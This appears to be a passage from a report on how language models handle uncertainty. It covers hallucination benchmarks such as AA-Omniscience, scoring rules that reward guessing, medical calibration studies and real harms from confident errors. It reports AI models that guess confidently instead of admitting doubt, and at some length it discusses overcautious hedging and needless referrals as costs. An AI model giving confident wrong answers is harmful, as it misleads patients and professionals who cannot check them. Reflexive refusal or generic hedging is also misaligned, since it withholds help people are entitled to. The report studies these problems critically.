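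Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot reach 100% in real use, so more accurate models will still need to abstain sometimes. Models that search the web can get almost every SimpleQA question right, but some real questions are ambiguous or ask for information that isn't available, such as Kalai's birthday, which might not be on any web page.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

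Many researchers have built separate tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". Since then, at least one hallucination benchmark has become part of a widely used ranking.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues cite the argument about guessing as a reason to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. The benchmark's current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis says that another language model marks each reply as correct,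 incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets 0. The error penalty is effectively 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The test also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

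hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Because the formula leaves out right answers, the rate can be very different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The table shows this for Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest net score, and for two hypothetical models. The percentage of questions Fable got wrong is its published accuracy of 79% minus its net score of 67, so its rate is approximate.

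| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 40% | 3% | 57% | 37 | 5% | 7% |
| Imaginary model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% | – |

Fable's hallucination rate of 57% means that when the model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it abstained or answered in part. Only about one in eight of all its answers is false.

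The ranking also depends on the penalty for an error. If the penalty were 9 instead of 1, Fable would score about −29 and the cautious model 13.

### Current results

AA-Omniscience scores have risen quickly. When the test first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable's 67 is far higher, even though Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder for most models by removing questions that had become too easy.

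Much of the improvement seems to come from knowing more facts. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). These figures imply that Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level. A test that penalized errors more heavily would have shown a decline.

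OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Only Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra.

Google's Gemini 4 models show that a leading developer can build a model that rarely guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis recorded on the current questions. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model scored above 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, their accuracy can be at most about 66%. The two Gemini models therefore gave fewer right answers than Fable as well as far fewer wrong ones. It is unclear from these results whether they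 withheld answers that would have been right or knew fewer of the facts.

LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, came third with 8%, so a low rate is not a sign of a capable model. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in that language, whereas one with a little Māori has to work out which questions it can answer.

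Developers could raise these scores by training on the published questions, but the evidence suggests they haven't gained much this way. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

### How much an overall ranking rewards abstention

Most people see a model's overall rank before its hallucination rate. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in January 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to the index and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the tests in the survey by Kalai and colleagues. In September, the company also removed the hardest part of GPQA because leading models had nearly mastered it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

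Replacing old tests has not changed the basic incentive much. In version 5.0.1 of the Index, AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the score, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis's published rules for the other eight tests describe no credit for admitting that a question or task is too hard. Humanity's Last Exam remains in a refined version that still asks models for their confidence, but only their accuracy on it counts toward the Index.

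For many of these tests, "I don't know" would be an odd response. A model that repairs software can often run the program to check its work, and an unfinished repair may be no more useful than a faulty one. Scoring both as zero is still an answer-seeking objective, because a model gains no points by warning that its repair may not work.

Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can also unintentionally lower a model's score when it gives a right answer instead of abstaining. Suppose a model has Fable's results on the 3,000 questions, with 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 abstentions. If it replaces one abstention with a right answer, its higher accuracy adds 0.0033 points to the Index. But its hallucination rate also rises slightly, because its 360 wrong answers are now divided by 629 wrong answers and abstentions instead of 630, and this subtracts 0.0045 points.

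This happens only when a model already gets most questions right and answers many of the rest incorrectly. For a model that gets 50% of questions right, gets 25% wrong and abstains on 25%, answering one more question raises the Index if the answer is more than about 67% likely to be right. The net score has a fixed threshold of 50%, and a right answer never lowers it, so it gives developers a clearer incentive.

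Another approach is to give no credit to a piece of work that contains even one serious error. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of legal tasks outside the Index, where a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. A model can then protect its score by leaving out a doubtful claim that the task does not require.

### Developers' written rules

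OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, also covers how they should handle uncertainty. According to Kalai and colleagues, its guidance in 2025 was that a model should indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. The December 2025 version ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

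Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it does not specify how much worse an error is than an abstention. Penalties of 0.01 and 9 points per error both fit it, but the first favours answering at 1% confidence and the second only above 90%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model in 2026, uses a net score that specifies the penalty. Like AA-Omniscience, it adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which favours answering only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this scoring better than plain accuracy, but they note that a 50% threshold will not suit every use.

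OpenAI's recent hallucination rates do not show how well its models follow its guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate includes both wrong answers in which the model's confidence was justified and guesses that it should have withheld or hedged. Separating the two would require a test that records the model's internal uncertainty, the wording of its answer, and whether the answer was right.

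## Confident errors in medicine and other high-stakes work

A wrong drug dose from a language model can put someone in hospital. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Many of them can't check the answer, so they depend on its wording to judge when to ask someone else.

### Confidence on medical exam questions

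Researchers often study medical calibration with multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to mark. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the models rated their certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt.

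| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

All six models have newer successors. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, and GPT-5 mini was as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had about 1.5 times the calibration error. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore get one whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

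Smaller differences in the table mean little. The researchers calculated ECE on 100 questions per specialty and averaged the results. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions by chance. The gap of 0.003 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is far too small to rank them.

Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so the social and preventive medicine questions may have been harder or more ambiguous.

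ECE does not measure how often a model is confidently wrong, though Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten. A model that always states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but only one in 20 of its answers is wrong, while a model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0 even though one in five is wrong. To count confident errors, researchers need to choose a confidence threshold and count the wrong answers above it.

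Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models, the best of which was GPT-4o, on 2,522 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. They compared each model's stated confidence with the probability of the token for its chosen letter. Stated confidence was typically between 90% and 100% in every model, including Phi-3 Mini, which got only 56.5% of the questions right. The AUROC of stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3 Mini, about the level of chance, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The AUROC of token probability was 0.71 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o.

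However, users could not read those token probabilities as the chance that an answer was correct. The best cut-off for separating GPT-4o's right and wrong answers rounded to 100%, so even a 99% probability was a reason to doubt the answer. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which Claude and Gemini did not provide at the time, and it is much simpler to apply to a single letter than to a paragraph of advice. On exam questions from mainland China, token probability only weakly separated right from wrong answers in the two smallest models, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

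### Questions that call for doubt

An exam question normally has a right answer among its options, but a patient's question may lack essential information or have no known answer. Griot and colleagues therefore included two kinds of multiple-choice questions in MetaMedQA, introduced in 2025: some whose right answer is missing from the options and others that nobody can answer. They concluded that language models lacked the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, that medical reasoning requires.

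*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test on 1,373 questions with an older small model and a much stronger one from 2026.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

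GPT-5.5's stated confidence was a useful guide to its errors, unlike that of most of the 2024 models. But the model still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in wrong answers remained high. Its Brier score of 0.112 was only slightly better than the 0.128 it would have got by stating 84.9% confidence every time. A model with an ECE of 0.062 can therefore still fail often on the questions where doubt matters most. The two models differ in both size and age, so the comparison can't show which difference accounts for the improvement.

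The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a simpler version of the missing-answer test, used by Suhana Bedi and colleagues. They took 100 MedQA questions, replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice. The models' performance fell, sometimes by more than half, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. The models may have learned to look for a familiar answer, and may also have learned that one of the listed options is usually right.

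*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally suggest a risk of bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Fifty-three of the questions include an option to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the four best models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1) scored between 48% and 52%. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 claimed that special cuffs, which do not exist, can measure it on the forehead.

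To estimate confidence, the researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured how often the answers agreed. All four models were overconfident, and smaller models were worse. This measures internal uncertainty, so it doesn't show how confident the answers would have sounded to a doctor.

The researchers also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. They classed DeepSeek-R1 as "confidently incorrect" on 40% of these, but the label only means that it answered each one correctly in at most four of 15 attempts. Its wrong answers may have differed from one another, which would be a sign of uncertainty. Because the questions were designed to exploit the models' habits, the models' accuracy here is a poor estimate of their accuracy with ordinary patients. Developers have since released much stronger models.

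Script concordance tests measure how doctors revise a diagnosis or treatment when they get new information. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that language models often did worse than senior residents on these tests because of overconfidence. Revising a judgment is a different skill from rating one's confidence in a single answer, since a model could start with a reasonable level of doubt and then give too much weight to the next piece of evidence.

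### HealthBench and open-ended advice

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, comes closer to ordinary use because it contains realistic health conversations, each with scoring criteria written by physicians. One of its seven themes, "responding under uncertainty", tests whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately when a case is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

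OpenAI's recent model reports give total scores but no separate scores for this theme. In figures that OpenAI corrected in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench and 36.6 on its harder subset. GPT-4o had scored 32.0 and 0.0 in OpenAI's earlier tests. OpenAI now adjusts scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, but the older figures may not include this adjustment. Without it, a model could gain points by adding caveats that few readers need. OpenAI also believes that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", so small gains between recent models may mean little.

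*MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models that run on phones and laptops, does give scores for the uncertainty theme.

| Model | Uncertainty theme, full test | Uncertainty theme, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| MedPsy 4B | 76.3 | 61.0 |
| MedPsy 1.7B | 74.0 | 58.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 66.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 64.3 | 42.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Thinking | 56.3 | 31.0 |

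The scores come from the most lenient of three AI graders, which gave another model 77 overall while the strictest gave it 58, so they don't establish that MedPsy 4B handles uncertainty better than GPT-6 Astra. The comparison within the table is fairer, and it shows that a small model can outscore one several times its size.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, on health questions from HealthBench. Among uncertainty-theme questions whose criteria covered inaccurate or harmful content, 27.5% of the overviews contained such content. The published figures for all seven themes imply an overall rate of about 22%. These figures don't show whether the overviews hedged that content.

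Even physicians disagree about how to mark some of these answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied. Uncertainty that nobody could have resolved made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if physicians disagree more about conversations with missing information, a benchmark's scores for recognising what is missing will be noisier.

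A model can also describe uncertainty well while reaching a debatable conclusion. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care. In 20 of its most ambiguous cases, a physician agreed with GPT-5.4's judgement half the time, but rated its account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case. The same physician agreed with the middle judgement of a panel of doctors in six cases. The evidence is limited because it comes from one reviewer and few cases, but it suggests that explaining the uncertainty usefully may be a more realistic goal in such cases than giving a single correct verdict.

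### Disclaimers and words for risk

Language models give medical disclaimers much less often than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average rate fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

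Disclaimers did become less common, but the averages make the decline look more regular than it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, had a disclaimer rate of 57.2%. The researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without one could still have told the user to get help. For medical images, the study reports an average of 1.05% in 2025, but its own figures for individual models average about 10%, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

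A disclaimer is also different from expressed uncertainty about a particular answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The topic, rather than the chance of an error, seems to have triggered them. The same warning on every answer can remind people that they are not talking to a doctor, but it can't help them find the wrong answers, so losing it removes very little information about individual errors.

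Specific words for risk could convey more if models used them reliably. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied how language models explain another program's predictions, such as a patient's chance of a severe drug reaction. Nine models chose from seven phrases for the likelihood, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and from seven others for how certain the estimate was.

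The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but they did not always use stronger phrases for higher probabilities. They were worse at expressing the certainty of an estimate than the likelihood itself. Giving them the key statistics, so that they only had to choose the words, did not solve the problem.

The scoring method may partly explain the low score for certainty. The researchers penalised models that did not use all seven phrases, but even the least certain estimates were equivalent to about 50 observations, so a model could reasonably decline to call them "completely uncertain". Most of the nine models were also small, although the nine included GPT-5.4.

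Experts make similar mistakes when they describe risk. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat in its highest group of carcinogens. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute much of the resulting alarm to a failure to explain that the group reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. A chatbot could repeat that classification accurately and still mislead someone about their own risk.

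### How errors lead to harm

Evidence of actual harm has to come from outside benchmarks, where errors harm nobody. A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT and needed hospital treatment for bromide poisoning. His doctors did not have the original conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. The reply noted that context matters but did not include a specific health warning, which might have protected him. A single case cannot establish how often such harm happens.

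Benchmarks measure how often models give risky answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the harm rate was 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.5% for GPT-5.4, although their total scores were only about five points apart (72.1 and 66.8). Nobody knows how many real users would have followed the harmful advice.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations, and in June 2026 it reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share itself, so it is unclear how many errors remain or how many sounded confident. Even if only one in 10,000 of the weekly health users received a dangerous answer, that would be 23,000 people a week.

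Whether people act on an error depends partly on how the chatbot words it. In the 2024 experiment described near the start, people answered medical questions more accurately when the chatbot expressed first-person doubt. This is the best evidence in this report that hedging can reduce harm, but the experiment did not measure decisions about the participants' own health.

Accurate advice can also fail to help. In a 2025 randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford, about 1,300 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or, in the control group, with their usual sources of information. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Better calibration cannot fix this if users leave out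 important symptoms or overlook the right suggestion in a reply.

Clinicians have more knowledge to help them catch an error. The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with Karan Singhal of OpenAI, mentions a randomised trial at Penda Health, a healthcare provider in Kenya, in which patients whose doctors used an AI assistant had significantly better outcomes. This is stronger evidence of benefit than any exam score, but the trial tested the assistant as a whole. Researchers would need to show doctors the same wrong advice in confident and hedged wording to find out how much confident errors mislead them.

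Lawyers have also trusted confident errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, it said yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers could have found the error in minutes by searching a legal database, but patients often have no comparable way to check medical advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that two new ChatGPT models had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. It does not give a separate figure for law or measure how often the models hedged their remaining errors.

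### The cost of too much caution

A chatbot that answered every health question with "please consult a doctor" would make few factual errors but help almost nobody. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives such generic hedges only 2 points out of 5. A reply that names the source of the doubt, for example by saying that ruling out a condition requires a chest X-ray, earns 3. To earn all 5, a reply must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and suggest a proportionate next step where one would help.

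Needless referrals can also do harm by frightening patients or filling emergency departments. A test that counted only missed emergencies would give a perfect score to a model that sent everyone to hospital. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a way to measure needless referrals using 453 HealthBench conversations, which physicians had classed as emergencies (139), non-emergencies (134) or cases that depended on further facts (180). The method counts how often a model sends people in the last two groups straight to emergency care.

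The table uses exam results from Bentegeac and colleagues to show what is lost by withholding doubtful answers. Its figures are calculated from their published rates for GPT-4o, scaled to 1,000 questions, with the best cut-off for each signal.

| Signal used to decide | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 587 | 29 | 303 | 81 |
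| Token probability | 703 | 14 | 187 | 96 |

Token probability is better in every column. It removes 87% of the errors, but it withholds about two right answers for every wrong one. If withholding an answer has no other downside, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

In medicine, withholding an answer often does have a cost, such as a night of untreated pain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention costs A points. The threshold from reinforcement learning then becomes

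p > (L − A) / (1 + L)

where p is the chance that the answer is right. The costs in the table are invented to show how the threshold moves.

| Question | Cost of an error (L) | Cost of abstaining (A) | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this hand cream need to go in the fridge? | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Can I take these two medicines together? (A pharmacist is nearby) | 19 | 0 | 95% |
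| Can I take these two medicines together? (In pain, no help until morning) | 19 | 3 | 80% |

The right confidence threshold for answering can differ between two people who ask about the same medicines. A chatbot can also give a qualified answer rather than simply answering or abstaining. At 80% confidence, it could say that the medicines are probably safe together, name the symptom that would signal a problem, and recommend checking with a pharmacist in the morning.

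Referrals need a separate calculation because missing an emergency is much worse than making an unnecessary trip to hospital. If it is 99 times as bad, a model should recommend the trip whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. The model could be 95% sure that someone's chest pain is harmless and still be right to send them to hospital. Telling the person that the pain is probably harmless but that they should still go would be more honest than exaggerating the danger, and more useful than only telling them to go.

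None of these thresholds works if the confidence is badly calibrated. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a confidence above 98% for 91% of its wrong exam answers, so a 95% threshold would have let almost all of its errors through.

### Links to particular training choices

Most of these studies test finished models, so they can't trace a clinical error to a particular dataset or reward. Boie and colleagues suggest that some training methods may preserve a model's sense of its own uncertainty better than others, but they did not test any. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot identify the design changes behind the loss of disclaimers because companies do not publish how their safety features work. Preference training that favours a confident style could have contributed, as could a deliberate decision to remove repetitive warnings.

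One experiment in *MedPsy* fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model three times on the same 170,000 prompts, changing only the source of the example answers. Multiple-choice test scores differed by at most 0.41 points, but HealthBench scores differed much more.

| Source of the example answers | Multiple-choice average | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming-R1 32B | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 63.0 | 71.0 |
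| Both | 63.4 | 60.0 |

This is good evidence that the choice of example answers can change the quality of medical advice without changing exam results. A developer who looked only at the exams would have had no reason to prefer the better source. But the researchers did not publish scores for the uncertainty theme in this experiment, so the improvement could have come from more complete answers or clearer communication rather than better expression of uncertainty.

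The finished MedPsy 4B scores 12 points higher on HealthBench's uncertainty theme than the Qwen3 model it started from. Its overall score rose by 11 points, which suggests that the gain on uncertainty was part of a general improvement. The model went through two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, so the 12-point gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

MedPsy's fine-tuning data may also have left a gap that HealthBench does not reveal. For about 2.1 million training questions, the researchers instructed the question-writing model to include all the necessary information and exactly four options, one of them correct. Those instructions exclude questions with missing details or no correct option, which MetaMedQA tests. A model trained on such data could learn that one of the options is always right, although nobody has shown that MedPsy did.

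The fine-tuning experiments on MedQA described earlier provide the clearest causal evidence. Changing the labels and weights given to unknown facts changed how often a small model marked its answers "I don't know". The version that marked more of its wrong answers this way also marked far more of its right ones. Which version would be safer depends on whether users can consult a doctor when the model declines.
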